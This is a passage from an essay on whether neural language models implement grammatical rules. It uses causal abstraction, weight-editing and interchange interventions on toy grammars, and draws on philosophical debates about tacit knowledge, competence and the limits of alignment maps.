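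Whatever the distances represent, Chen and Chin emphasise that their intervention shows only effects on later representations. They leave open whether the models' behaviour relies on those representations, so the experiment doesn't establish that the network uses the structure for prediction. A simple extension could test this. After "What did she expect him", the next word is very likely to be "to". Replacing the state of "expect" with that of "think" should make "to" less likely. If the distances matter for behaviour, this effect should also be weaker in the models where the distances moved the wrong way.

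## Treating rules as mechanisms shared by many computations

The parser, the derivation and the constraints all give an experimenter values to change, such as the grammatical number of one phrase in one sentence. The rules stay fixed, so such a change can only show that a network behaved as a rule requires in that case. The fourth proposal is to treat a rule as a mechanism that many computations share, change it, and check whether everything that depends on it changes too.

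### Changing a rule instead of a value

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues extend the theory from interventions that fix a value or replace a mechanism to interventions that transform a mechanism, taking the old one and returning a new one. They compare the three kinds in a model with two variables, where X is a digit and Y is true if X is greater than 5:

| Kind of intervention | Example |
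|---|---|
| Fix a value | Y is true, whatever X is |
| Replace a mechanism | Y is true if X is 5 or less |
| Transform a mechanism | Y is the opposite of what its current mechanism gives |

The last two, the replacement and the transformation, have the same effect the first time we apply them. Repeating the replacement changes nothing, but repeating the transformation restores the original model. Transformations can therefore violate the requirement that a later intervention on a variable overrides an earlier one. Some kinds satisfy it, such as fixing one digit of a number and leaving the others alone. If we set the tens digit of 472 to 9 and the units digit to 5, we get 495 in either order, and setting the tens digit again overrides the first change to it.

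Geiger and colleagues do not apply this to grammars, but a rule in a chart parser resembles a digit in a number. Each cell's mechanism contains the whole list of rules, and we want to change one rule while keeping the rest. Changing two different rules gives the same result in either order, and a later change to the same rule replaces the earlier one. Changes to rules therefore satisfy the requirement, and the general condition for abstraction can cover them. A high-level intervention that changes a rule then corresponds to a change in the network's weights, which are part of its units' mechanisms. Constructive abstraction does not cover these interventions, because its definition includes only interventions that fix values.

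In the toy grammar, a noun phrase takes its number from its head. Suppose we change this so that it takes its number from its last noun. Simple noun phrases like "the key" stay the same, because they have only one noun. In every noun phrase that contains a prepositional phrase, the mechanism changes:

```
Before    number of cell(i–k)  :=  number of the smaller noun phrase at its start
After     number of cell(i–k)  :=  number of word k
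```

Every noun phrase in the toy language ends in a noun, so word k is the last noun. Its cell is already a parent of cell(i–k), so the change requires no new dependency. In "the key near the doors near the door sticks", it affects the six noun phrases as follows:

| Noun phrase | Head rule | Last-noun rule |
|---|---|---|
| the key | singular | singular |
| the doors | plural | plural |
| the door | singular | singular |
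| the key near the doors | singular | **plural** |
| the doors near the door | plural | **singular** |
| the key near the doors near the door | singular | singular |

Two phrases switch number, but the parser still accepts the sentence. In the shorter "the key near the doors sticks", the whole subject becomes plural, so the parser rejects "sticks" and accepts "stick".

The change also reverses the results of the earlier interchange interventions. In "the key near the door sticks", making "the key" plural led to a rejection, but making "door" plural did not. Under the last-noun rule, only making "door" plural leads to a rejection. An experimenter can therefore edit the weights and repeat the interventions on the edited network, which is a much more demanding test than looking at the new verdicts.

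### One mechanism or many copies

A network could follow the head rule everywhere without having a single mechanism for it. It might have one copy of the rule for words 1–5, another for words 1–8, and so on. Fixing values can't distinguish this network from one with a shared mechanism, because every cell responds to its parents in the same way in both. An ordinary causal model can't express the difference either. It lists a mechanism for each variable, and if two of these are the same function, nothing in the model indicates whether one part of the network or two compute it. We can express the difference by adding variables for the rule:

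```
Shared    cell(1–5) := f(R,  its parents)      cell(1–8) := f(R,  its parents)
Copied    cell(1–5) := f(R1, its parents)      cell(1–8) := f(R2, its parents)
```

Suppose we take subjects with one prepositional phrase, such as "the key near the doors", and edit the weights until the network continues them with "stick". We then try "the key near the door near the doors". If the rule is shared, the network should continue this with "stick" too. If we have edited only the copy of the rule for words 1–5, it will still produce "sticks".

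This works only if we find the edit using some constructions and test it on others. If we edited every copy at once, the second network would behave exactly like the first, and both would meet the condition for abstraction.

Each layer of a transformer applies the same weights to every word, so a rule that it applies at the fifth word is also available at the eighth. But different layers have different weights, and a network may have to build larger phrases in later layers. A transformer could therefore have a separate copy of the head rule for each level of the tree. Looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, could use one copy at every level.

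### Evans's test

Gareth Evans proposed his criterion for knowing a rule in 1981, in a discussion of theories of meaning. The standard example, which the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts, is a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 sentences. Three theories assign the same meanings to all of them:

| Theory | Axioms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100, one for each sentence |
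| 2 | 21: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them |
| 3 | 20: one for each name and one for each predicate, which includes how it combines with names |

Speakers who understand all 100 sentences conform to all three theories. Evans suggested that to know a theory tacitly is to have a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. Wright (1986) explains in *How can the theory of meaning be a philosophical project?* that, on this proposal, the correct theory depends on the causal structure of the physical states that constitute these dispositions. If one state explains everything a speaker can do with a name, the speaker should gain or lose those abilities together. Someone who forgets a name would then stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it, as the second theory implies, whereas the first theory would allow them to lose any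 one of the ten and keep the rest.

Martin Davies, another philosopher, constructed a case in which this evidence misleads. A speaker has memorised all 100 sentences, each in its own cell of a ten-by-ten grid, with one row for each name. Each cell needs two nutrients, one supplied by row and the other by column. If the supply to a row fails, the speaker loses every sentence with that name, as if they had lost an axiom for it, though they never had one. Davies argues that the evidence misleads because the nutrient supply isn't sensitive to the information in the cells. He therefore also considered how speakers revise what they know. If a speaker with a real axiom for a name learns that the name refers to someone else, revising the axiom corrects all ten sentences, but the speaker with the grid must correct each one separately.

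Revision can also distinguish the second theory from the third. A speaker with one separate principle for combining names and predicates could change it once for the whole language. Under the third theory, the speaker would have to make the same change ten times, just as each copy would need changing in a network with ten copies of a rule.

The nutrient example shows why experiments that disable parts of a network can be hard to interpret. If disabling a component destroys agreement in every construction, the component may contain the agreement rule, or it may supply something that separate copies of the rule all need. Replacing the head rule with the last-noun rule is closer to Davies's revision test, because the network has to produce new, specific results. The blog post asks why nobody could construct a similar counterexample for revision. One may well be possible, and some results on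 editing language models look like one.

Wright raises a different objection, that a theory whose form matches the causal structure may reflect sensitivity only to syntax, not to meaning. This is a problem for a theory of meaning, but not for a competence grammar of syntax, which is only meant to capture sensitivity to syntax.

### Can language models meet Davies's conditions?

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. In 1990, Davies set three conditions for attributing knowledge of a rule to a network:

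- *Semantic description*: the network's inputs and outputs represent something.
- *Causal systematicity*: when several input-output pairs fit a common pattern, one component mechanism mediates all of them.
- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs that fit the pattern share a physical property that engages this mechanism. (This is a special use of "syntactic" and has nothing to do with grammar.)

Davies doubted that networks with distributed representations could meet the third condition. The pattern of activity for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no property that always engages the same mechanism. Budding proposes a weaker condition, that the network places inputs with similar meanings close together, which leads it to process them in similar ways. She argues that a transformer's embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers, meets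 this condition.

For a grammatical rule to apply to all singular nouns, their representations need to share a particular component, such as a position along one direction. The nouns don't need to be close in meaning. "Key" is closer in meaning to "keys" than to "idea", but it takes the same verb form as "idea". Davies's original condition may be achievable in this form, since a rotation of the kind Geiger and colleagues use can reveal a common coordinate in states that otherwise differ. The condition may even be easier to meet than Budding assumes, because a standard transformer's embedding layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and context changes the representation only in later layers.

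For causal systematicity, Budding relies mainly on a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in the language model GPT-J. They disrupted the model's activity, then restored parts of it to see which ones brought back the right answer. This pointed to certain feedforward blocks in the middle layers, which process each word's state separately. They then changed the weights of one such block so that the words "Eiffel Tower" would produce "Rome" instead of "Paris". The edited model usually gave the new location for paraphrases of the prompt too, and its answers about most unrelated facts stayed the same. Budding infers that the block functions as a causal common factor.

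This inference is the weak point of the argument. Suppose the original network had stored the tower's location separately for each way of asking about it. All the questions would still contain the words "Eiffel Tower", so an edit that attaches "Rome" to those words could override all the copies at once, creating a common factor that wasn't there before. A successful edit shows what the edited network does, but it is much weaker evidence about how the original one worked.

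Budding reports a result that makes this worry more serious. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the place the restoration experiments had identified. Budding concludes that those experiments may not reliably locate common factors, and suggests that a factor may extend over several layers. Alternatively, many places along the route from the question to the answer may be able to carry an override. As a control, one could apply the same edit to a network known to have memorised each case separately. If the edit generalises just as well there, its generalisation is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

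Facts are also easier to edit than rules. An edit about the Eiffel Tower has one subject, whose name appears in every relevant prompt, whereas the head rule applies to an unlimited number of noun phrases with no word in common. A similar override is still possible for a rule. Weight changes near the output could make the predicted verb agree with the nearest noun in every sentence, as the last-noun rule requires, while earlier layers still apply the old head rule. But the network would still represent "the doors near the door" as plural internally, and interchange interventions on such phrases could expose the override.

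### Stored and embodied rules

Calling a rule a shared mechanism does not settle what kind of thing the rule is. Stabler (1983), in *How are grammars represented?*, considers the idea that a grammar governs language use as a program governs a computer. He distinguishes three levels of theory. A first-level theory specifies which function a system computes. A second-level theory also specifies the program, the steps by which the system computes that function. A third-level theory also includes the claim that the program is encoded in the system's memory and that this encoding controls what the system does.

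Many machines have only the first two. A pocket calculator may have circuits that carry out the steps of long division without containing any instructions for it. Fixed circuits can perform any computation that a machine with a stored program can, so the computation alone can't show that a machine has a stored program. Stabler considers three kinds of evidence that linguists offer for a mentally represented grammar: how people understand sentences, the formal properties of the rules, and how children acquire language. He argues that none of it supports a third-level theory.

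The commentary *On levels* (1983) replies with the example of an arcade machine that can play only Pac-Man unless its circuits are altered. People speak thousands of languages, but their brains presumably don't differ in the structures relevant to language. *On levels* concludes that grammars are a hybrid, with some parts fixed and others more like a program. This is a reasonable argument against a completely fixed circuit, but neural networks weaken it, because two copies of the same network can learn Finnish and Japanese by adjusting their weights, and neither needs a stored list of rules.

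In a later exchange, Stabler criticised Berwick and Weinberg for treating transformational grammar as a first-level theory. They answered that their position doesn't commit them to viewing a grammar as a first-level approximation of a parser.

A third reply accepts most of Stabler's case and denies that it matters much. Pereplyotchik (2011), in *Psychological and Computational Models of Language Comprehension*, grants for the sake of argument that there is no good evidence for a stored grammar. The alternative is a grammar that the brain's circuits *embody*. Deductive parsing shows the difference:

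```
Stored      [B, i–j]  and  [C, (j+1)–k]  give  [A, i–k]
            if the list contains A → B C

Embodied    [NP[sg], i–j]  and  [VP[sg], (j+1)–k]  give  [S, i–k]
            [P, i–j]       and  [NP[sg], (j+1)–k]  give  [PP, i–k]
            ... and so on for each rule
```

The first parser has one general inference rule and looks up the grammar's rules in a list. The second replaces the list with a separate inference rule for each rule of the grammar. Both prove the same items. Pereplyotchik argues that if we build a chart parser as a fixed circuit, we must also build in the grammar it used, so the grammar still guides the parsing.

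We need a criterion for when a circuit embodies a grammar, since otherwise any circuit with the right outputs would qualify. Pereplyotchik takes his from Davies. In a later summary, *Psychological and Computational Models of Sentence Processing*, he requires each rule to have a unique causal mechanism that mediates the computation of all the structures that fall under it. A network with a separate copy of the head rule for each position conforms to the grammar but doesn't embody it in this sense.

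A stored rule is a value that an intervention can overwrite in memory without changing the machinery that applies it, whereas an embodied rule is itself a mechanism. A language model might have both kinds. If a prompt says that verbs agree with the last noun, and the model does so, its temporary activity must encode the new rule, while its usual agreement rule remains in the weights. In the high-level model, a variable R can stand for either kind of rule. Finding that one change affects all the right computations therefore supports a shared rule, but doesn't show whether the network stores or embodies it.

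### Devitt's doubts about both

The philosopher Michael Devitt is sceptical of both options. In *Ignorance of Language* (2006), he argues that linguistics describes a linguistic reality, the sentences that people speak and write, and is not part of psychology. On his view, a grammar can be true of those sentences whatever goes on inside the speakers. He finds the claim that the mind represents linguistic rules implausible and unsupported.

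One of his arguments is that using a stored grammar would be inefficient, because listeners would have to test what they hear against the structures that the rules generate, and there are far too many. Pereplyotchik answers that this is a problem only for the simplest parsers. A chart parser stores partial results and reuses them, so it never goes through the complete trees one by one.

Devitt's doubts about embodied rules are harder to dismiss. He argues that rules describing the structure of sentences may be the wrong sort to govern a process, and he tentatively favours an account of comprehension as "a fairly brute-causal associationist process". Pereplyotchik replies that structural rules need not be the steps of the process, because a parsing algorithm can use them as data. This shows how a grammar could be involved, but whether one is involved in a given system is an empirical question,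 and Devitt's alternative is a serious possibility for a neural network. For example, the ten-state device for the toy language produces all the right verdicts without any mechanism for combining a noun phrase with a prepositional phrase.

Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*, accuses Devitt of attacking a straw man, the view that speakers have an unconscious, belief-like attitude to the rules of their language. Slezak points out that Chomsky explicitly rejects this interpretation and uses a computational notion of representation. If so, Devitt's arguments about belief don't affect Chomsky. They don't affect the shared-mechanism proposal either, since it attributes no beliefs. Evans himself held that tacit knowledge differs from belief. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous can use that belief to protect their family, harm an enemy or build up a tolerance,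 whereas tacit knowledge of a grammar is used only for speaking and understanding the language.

### Prediction, judgement and interpretation

It should serve both of these, however. Chomsky wanted a grammar to be neutral between speaking and listening, and for Evans tacit knowledge is "exclusively manifested in speaking and understanding a language". If a network has one mechanism for a rule, changing it should therefore affect every use of the language that depends on the rule. For the toy grammar, we can add the noun "sheep", which has the same form in the singular and the plural, and the verb forms "sleeps" and "sleep". Changing the head rule to the last-noun rule should then have these effects:

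| Use | Example | Head rule | Last-noun rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | the key near the doors … | sticks | stick |
| Judgement | "the key near the doors stick" | unacceptable | acceptable |
| Interpretation | "the sheep near the doors sleep" | several sheep | one sheep or several |

In the last row, the plural verb shows that there is more than one sheep only if it agrees with "sheep". Under the last-noun rule, it agrees with "doors", so there could be one sheep or several.

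For people, some evidence for such neutrality comes from structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure one has recently encountered. In a 1990 experiment by Kathryn Bock and Helga Loebell, which Pereplyotchik describes, people read sentences aloud and then described pictures of one person giving something to another. Those who had read a sentence like "IBM moved a bigger computer to the Sears store" were more likely to use the structure of "Quentin gave a toy to Oliver" than that of "Quentin gave Oliver a toy". The computer sentence describes a change of location, so it resembles "Quentin gave a toy to Oliver" mainly in syntax.

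This suggests that reading and speaking use the same representations of structure. But reading aloud already includes speaking, so the effect could arise within production alone. Even if the effect transferred from listening alone to speaking, it would be evidence of shared structures, not of shared rules. In a later summary, Pereplyotchik says that the structures last for milliseconds while someone processes a sentence, whereas the rules are permanent features of the mechanism that builds them.

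In language models, judgement and production are hard to test independently of prediction. Researchers often measure a model's judgement by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences in a minimal pair. If an edit makes "stick" more likely after "the key near the doors", then "the key near the doors stick" automatically scores higher. Getting a separate judgement would require asking the model whether the sentence is acceptable. Producing text also uses the same computation as predicting it, so agreement between those two is little evidence about competence.

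Interpretation is the more informative comparison, but the existing evidence there is discouraging. Hanna and Mueller found that, for garden-path sentences, Gemma 2 2B's answers to questions and its next-word predictions relied on almost entirely different features. Their experiment concerned the analysis of particular sentences, so the two sets of features could still depend on a common rule, but that rule would have to operate earlier in the computation.

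One could also run the test by fine-tuning a model on sentences that follow the last-noun rule, using only next-word prediction and only subjects with one prepositional phrase. If the training changed a shared rule, the model should also interpret the sheep sentence differently and apply the new rule to longer subjects. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the training might have added a mechanism that copies the nearest noun's number without changing the original rule. Editing a small group of weights is more informative, provided that those weights were already involved in agreement.

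### What interventions can show about competence

*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews intervention studies of subject-verb agreement. In one, Samuel Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 features accounted for much of how a small model, Pythia-70M, chooses the verb form. Some of these features detect the main subject's number, and others detect the start of a phrase or clause that separates the subject from the verb. The model then carries the subject's number to the end of the interruption. The features for simple sentences overlapped substantially with those for sentences with different kinds of interruption. Millière infers from this overlap that the model has a fairly general mechanism for agreement.

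This is probably the most direct evidence here for a shared rule, although the interventions changed features, which are values, rather than weights. Overlapping features could also belong to the steps before and after the rule, since the model must detect a noun's number and produce a verb in every kind of sentence. Millière reports that Karim Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes the number of nouns and the number of verbs in different subspaces and transfers information between them indirectly, over several layers. An agreement rule would have to be part of this transfer.

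Researchers disagree about whether such findings are evidence about competence. Millière discusses Gabe Dupre's argument that if human competence differs greatly from performance, there is little reason to expect a model trained to imitate performance to acquire the same competence. Even if interventions reveal how a model handles a construction, people may handle it differently. Millière accepts the conditional, but notes that many linguists think the gap between competence and performance is much smaller than it supposes. He concludes that, under carefully controlled conditions, interventions might give insight into human competence as well as performance.

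He also asks whether the distinction applies to the models themselves. One analogue is a model that has the right mechanism but feeds it the wrong value. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues studied cases where a recurrent network chose the wrong verb form. They trained a probe to read the subject's number from the network's activity, then shifted the activity slightly so that the probe's reading moved towards the correct number. This improved the network's accuracy, so the mistakes had come at least partly from a wrong record of the subject's number, and the part of the network that uses this record was working. A test based only on behaviour would have counted these mistakes as evidence against the rule.

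Another analogue is a model in which several circuits compete to determine the output. The philosophical article *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) allows for this with its "rogue" model, which has two systems, or two aspects of one system, only one of which embodies the competence theory. The article contrasts this with the standard view of neural networks, in which a competence theory describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour but the network has no tacit knowledge of the theory. A language model might have one circuit that follows the head rule and another that looks for the nearest noun. Changing the head rule would then alter the model's behaviour only when the first circuit determines the output. To test the rule fairly, an experimenter would first have to suppress the second circuit. The grammar would then be an abstraction of only one part of the network.

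## How close the fit and how simple the map must be

If a network has one circuit for the head rule and another that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, it will match the grammar only some of the time. A defender of the grammar can easily improve the result by calling the mismatches performance errors, or by trying more and more complicated alignment maps until the mismatches disappear. Both methods are sometimes legitimate, but either can make the test impossible to fail.

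### Grammatical but unacceptable

Chomsky's notion of competence is an idealisation. A competence grammar describes a speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by memory limits or anything else that interferes with using that knowledge.

One of Chomsky's examples of a grammatical but hardly acceptable sentence has the subject "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". The rules assign it a meaning in the same way as they do for easier sentences, so the students recognized the boy and the boy pointed out the man. Chomsky argued that no rule of grammar could exclude such sentences, and that a limit on how often a rule applies couldn't either, because different rules that each apply once can produce sentences that are just as hard.

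The difficulty comes from *centre-embedding*, in which one clause interrupts another that the listener must later resume. According to Chomsky, an ideal listener with fixed memory can handle any number of phrases that pile up at the left or right edge of a sentence, but not unlimited nesting. Yngve (1959) described a similar device for speaking, which applies phrase-structure rules and stores the categories it has yet to expand in a finite temporary memory. It can still produce sentences of unlimited length.

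The toy grammar has no centre-embedding, which is why a device with ten states can handle it. We can add some with relative clauses:

```
NP[n]  →  NP[n] RC              RC     →  that NP[m] V[m]
N[sg]  →  man, dog              N[pl]  →  men, dogs
V[sg]  →  loses, bites          V[pl]  →  lose, bite
```

The grammar now allows "the key that the men that the dog bites lose sticks". A listener has to remember the number of each verb that is still due:

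```
Words read                             Verbs still due, next one first
the key                                singular
the key that the men                   plural, singular
the key that the men that the dog      singular, plural, singular
  ... bites                            plural, singular
  ... bites lose                       singular
  ... bites lose sticks                (none)
```

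The sentence has depth three, because three verbs are due at once.

### Three models of one failure

Suppose a network predicts the right verbs at depths one and two, but at depth three it assigns equal probability to "sticks" and "stick" for the last verb. At least three high-level models could describe this network.

The first model is the grammar alone, with a parser that has unlimited memory. The second is the machine Chomsky and George Miller described, which has all the grammar's rules but a limited stack. If the stack holds two entries and drops the oldest when a third arrives, the machine loses the grammatical number of "the key" at depth three. The third model is a list of learned patterns, one for sentences like "the key sticks" and another for sentences like "the key that the men lose sticks". Each pattern has its own record of the nouns' grammatical numbers, and no pattern covers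 depth three.

The grammar alone gets the last verb right at depth three, so the network's behaviour already counts against it. The other two models, the limited stack and the list, both fail there, so only interventions can distinguish them. After "bites", the limited stack still contains "plural" for "lose", but its second place is empty. One intervention fills that place with the second entry from "the keys that the men", which is plural. The limited stack then produces "lose" followed by "stick". The list can't use the new entry because it has no active pattern to put the entry in.

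A second intervention uses only sentences that the network handles well. After "the key that the men lose", we replace the stored number of the verb still to come with the number stored after "the keys". A stack stores both numbers in the same place, so the last verb becomes plural. The list stores them in separate records because they belong to different patterns, so changing the record for the shorter pattern has no effect.

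| Last verb | Grammar alone | Limited stack | List of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth three, no intervention | sticks | no preference | no preference |
| Depth three, missing entry filled with "plural" | stick | stick | no preference |
| Depth two, number copied from "the keys" | stick | stick | sticks |

We must copy only the single entry. If we copied the network's whole state from "the keys that the men", even the list would continue correctly, because the rest of the sentence would fit the list's second pattern.

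Memory could be bounded in ways other than a limited stack. Chomsky thought that placing a phrase inside another of the same type, such as a relative clause inside a relative clause, might be harder than other nesting. A simple stack limit doesn't predict this. He suggested that a listener may have one procedure for each type of phrase and have trouble starting a procedure that is already running. A network limited in this way should do better when the nested phrases are of different types, even if the stack would be equally full.

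### Does the limit predict the failures?

The idealisation can easily become an excuse for a poor fit. Chomsky's list of things to ignore includes errors that are "random or characteristic", which covers nearly every error. If a network always makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, a determined defender of the grammar could still say that it has learned the head-noun rule but makes characteristic errors in applying it.

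In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky (1963) set a stricter standard. Any device with a finite memory will either miss some grammatical sentences or let in some ungrammatical ones, so every realistic model of a language user will fall short of the grammar. A good model falls short in the same places people do. The same standard can apply to networks. A limited stack should cause errors when too many verbs are due. After "the key near the doors", only one verb is due, so a memory limit can't explain the error if the network continues with "stick" instead of "sticks".

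Miller and Chomsky also applied the standard to models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. In one of their examples, fourteen words separate the subject "people" from its verb "are". With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, a model that covered that span would have to learn 10⁴⁵ possible contexts. The objection is strong against a list of word sequences but weaker against a list of abstract patterns such as "noun, that, noun, verb, verb", which needs far fewer entries.

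The evidence on networks doesn't clearly favour a stack limit. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which people stayed above chance on deeper embeddings, while the accuracy of one type of recurrent network collapsed and even strong transformers failed on long-range dependencies. Those models are several years old, and current ones may fail only at greater depths.

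*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probe accuracy for centre-embedded sentences rose with the depth of the clause. The paper attributes this to distance, because the most deeply nested subjects are closest to their verbs. The result also fits a stack that loses its oldest entry, which would fail first on the outermost subject. But accuracy fell with depth in right-branching sentences, which need little memory, and a stack limit doesn't predict that. Inserting "near the door" after a noun could separate the two explanations, because it increases the distance between subject and verb without changing how many verbs are still to come.

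People can often work out a hard sentence with pencil and paper, which is a good reason to say that they know the rules. Language models can be tested in a roughly similar way. Suppose a model fails when it has to continue a sentence directly, but succeeds without further training when it can first write down which verbs are still needed. That would favour a memory limit over a list of patterns as the explanation for the failure, though not conclusively, since the model might use a different mechanism when it writes out its analysis.

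### Scoring a partial match

The usual measure of fit is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchanges after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. For example, suppose we have ten sentences, eight of depth one or two and two of depth three, which form 90 ordered pairs of different sentences. The network has the two-place stack, and we test it against the grammar alone. Just before the last verb, we copy that verb's grammatical number from the source to the base. If the source is one of the eight shallow sentences, the network has the right number to copy, and the outputs agree for all 8 × 9 = 72 pairs. If the source is deep, the number is missing, and the outputs should agree by chance for about half of the 2 × 9 = 18 pairs. The expected accuracy is (72 + 9) / 90 = 90 percent.

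With two shallow sentences and eight deep ones, the same network scores only (18 + 36) / 90 = 60 percent. The score therefore depends on the choice of sentences as well as on the network.

A high score also means little until we know how well a rival rule would score. Suppose a network uses only the nearest noun's number, and in 90 percent of the test sentences this matches the subject's number. If we align the grammar's "number of the subject" with the place where the network stores the nearest noun's number, the grammar scores 90 percent, the same as it did for the network that does have the head rule.

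*Approximate abstraction* makes the idea of a partial match precise by allowing a limited error in the condition for causal abstraction:

```
distance( τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i)) )  ≤  η
```

The tolerance η (eta) is the largest difference we accept between the network's translated state and the state of the high-level model. If η is zero, the abstraction is exact. We can require the difference to stay within η for every intervention or only on average. Interchange intervention accuracy corresponds to the average version, with a distance of 0 when outputs match and 1 when they differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) applies a tolerance only to the output. It also points out that every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. A perfect fit is always available, so there must be another reason to want a high-level model.

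### Why a slightly false model may explain more

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network that solves the same/different task except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. The three-gate circuit describes this network slightly inaccurately. A modified circuit, with the exception written into a gate, describes it exactly, so strictly speaking the network implements the modified circuit.

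They still think the simpler circuit may explain more. It may better predict what the network does in new cases. If a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, the simple circuit also describes the behaviour the system is being corrected towards. And only the simple circuit lets us say that the network *misrepresents* the two objects as the same, because in the modified circuit the gate does exactly what its definition requires.

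The same applies to a grammar. We could describe a network exactly by listing every sentence it gets wrong as an exception to the grammar. But then we couldn't predict how the network would handle a new sentence, and we could no longer say that it had lost track of a subject's number. The grammar with a two-place stack is a better compromise because one extra assumption accounts for a class of failures. A defender who adds a new limitation after each failure is in effect listing exceptions.

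### Finding where an alignment holds

One can investigate whether the failures form a class. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) sort inputs by how well the high-level model describes them. They call two inputs *interchange-consistent* if swapping the aligned variables between them, in either direction, has the effect the high-level model predicts. They look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98 percent of pairs are consistent, then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group, to check that the grouping isn't an accident of the sample.

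In their simplest experiment, they trained a version of GPT-2 to compute "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are each true half the time. When they aligned the final answer with an early location in the network, the accuracy was about 78 percent. The inputs that this alignment described well were mostly ones for which "p and q" was false, so the answer depended only on r. The location seemed to hold r rather than the answer.

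The score fits this diagnosis. If r is true in the source, which happens half the time, the network and the high-level model both output "true". If r is false, they agree only when "p and q" has the same value in both inputs, which happens with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625. The expected accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81 percent.

Li and colleagues then added "p and q" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which led them to the individual variables p and q. The network therefore computed "(p and q) or r" rather than "(p or r) and (q or r)", although both formulas give the same answer for every input. Choosing between these formulas resembles choosing between two grammars that generate the same strings.

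The method also worked on a language model that had to retrieve items from a list of ten groups. A variable for the position of the requested group described the model well for the first three groups and the last one, but not for those in the middle. Separating the sentences on which a grammar describes the model well from those on which it doesn't could likewise show what kind of failure has occurred. A good fit only at depths one and two would support a memory limit, while a good fit only when the nearest noun has the same number as the subject would support the nearest-noun rule.

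Li and colleagues first discard all inputs that the network gets wrong, to separate failures of the interpretation from failures at the task. A test of a memory limit would have to keep those inputs, because the limit is supposed to explain exactly those errors.

A group can also be consistent for a trivial reason. In another experiment, Li and colleagues tried to isolate the language spoken in a city within Llama 3.1 8B. Overall accuracy was 14.3 percent, but it was about 98 percent within a group of mostly English-speaking cities and within a group of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change anything, so even an intervention with no effect would be counted as correct. They conclude that the alignment doesn't capture language in general. Similarly, consistent results on sentences that all have singular subjects would not be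 evidence that a network represents number.

### Any network, any parser

Excusing failures makes the test easier by changing what counts as a match. A powerful alignment map can produce the match itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that does the task. The theorem covers interchange interventions, including repeated ones, and has five assumptions:

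- One can number the possible inputs, as one can with strings of words.
- Two different inputs never produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right output for every input.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each input produces a different network state, the map can recover the input from that state and compute the algorithm's variables itself. An interchange creates combinations of values that no input produces. The map can assign these combinations to any network states that lead to the output the algorithm requires.

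The two toy grammars make opposite predictions, yet with unrestricted maps both come true in the same network. Making "the key" plural in "the key near the door sticks" led a CKY parser to reject the sentence if "near the door" attached to "the key", and to accept it if the phrase attached to "key". One map assigns the new combination to a network state that leads to "reject", and the other to a state that leads to "accept".

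Any parser that gives the same verdicts as the network would therefore count as implemented, whether it used CKY, Earley's algorithm or a covering grammar. So would the ten-state device for the original toy language. The test would be no more informative than the input-output model of a grammar.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. On the same/different task, a linear map worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, as Geiger and colleagues had found. The more powerful maps were nearly perfectly accurate in all layers. They reached over 80 percent accuracy even in untrained networks with random weights.

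They then tested four language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on completing sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a key to". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task, but they could align the algorithm with all four. For models with random weights, the alignment's accuracy was 100 percent.

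The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, since they can't do the task. They can still pass because every test uses the map, which can move the network into a state that produces the right answer. A sufficiently powerful map could presumably also make a network that fails at depth three appear to follow the grammar at that depth, so there would be no need to attribute the failure to performance limits.

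This is an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that implementing a computation is far too easy if it only requires a mapping from physical states to computational ones. Many philosophers hoped that requiring the right causal relations would solve this, but the theorem shows that it doesn't. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the network implements all these algorithms, because each map lets us control the network in the way that the algorithm describes. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. Someone who wants to know which grammar a network has learned is asking for an explanation in their sense, so the restrictions on the map still matter.

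### Linear maps

The most common restriction allows only linear maps, such as rotations, and the theorem doesn't apply to these. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most powerful map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say it doesn't formally justify preferring linear maps.

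A linear map may miss variables that a network really uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, so no linear map could separate the positions. A stack must also keep its entries in order, and a network might store one in the same way. But Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

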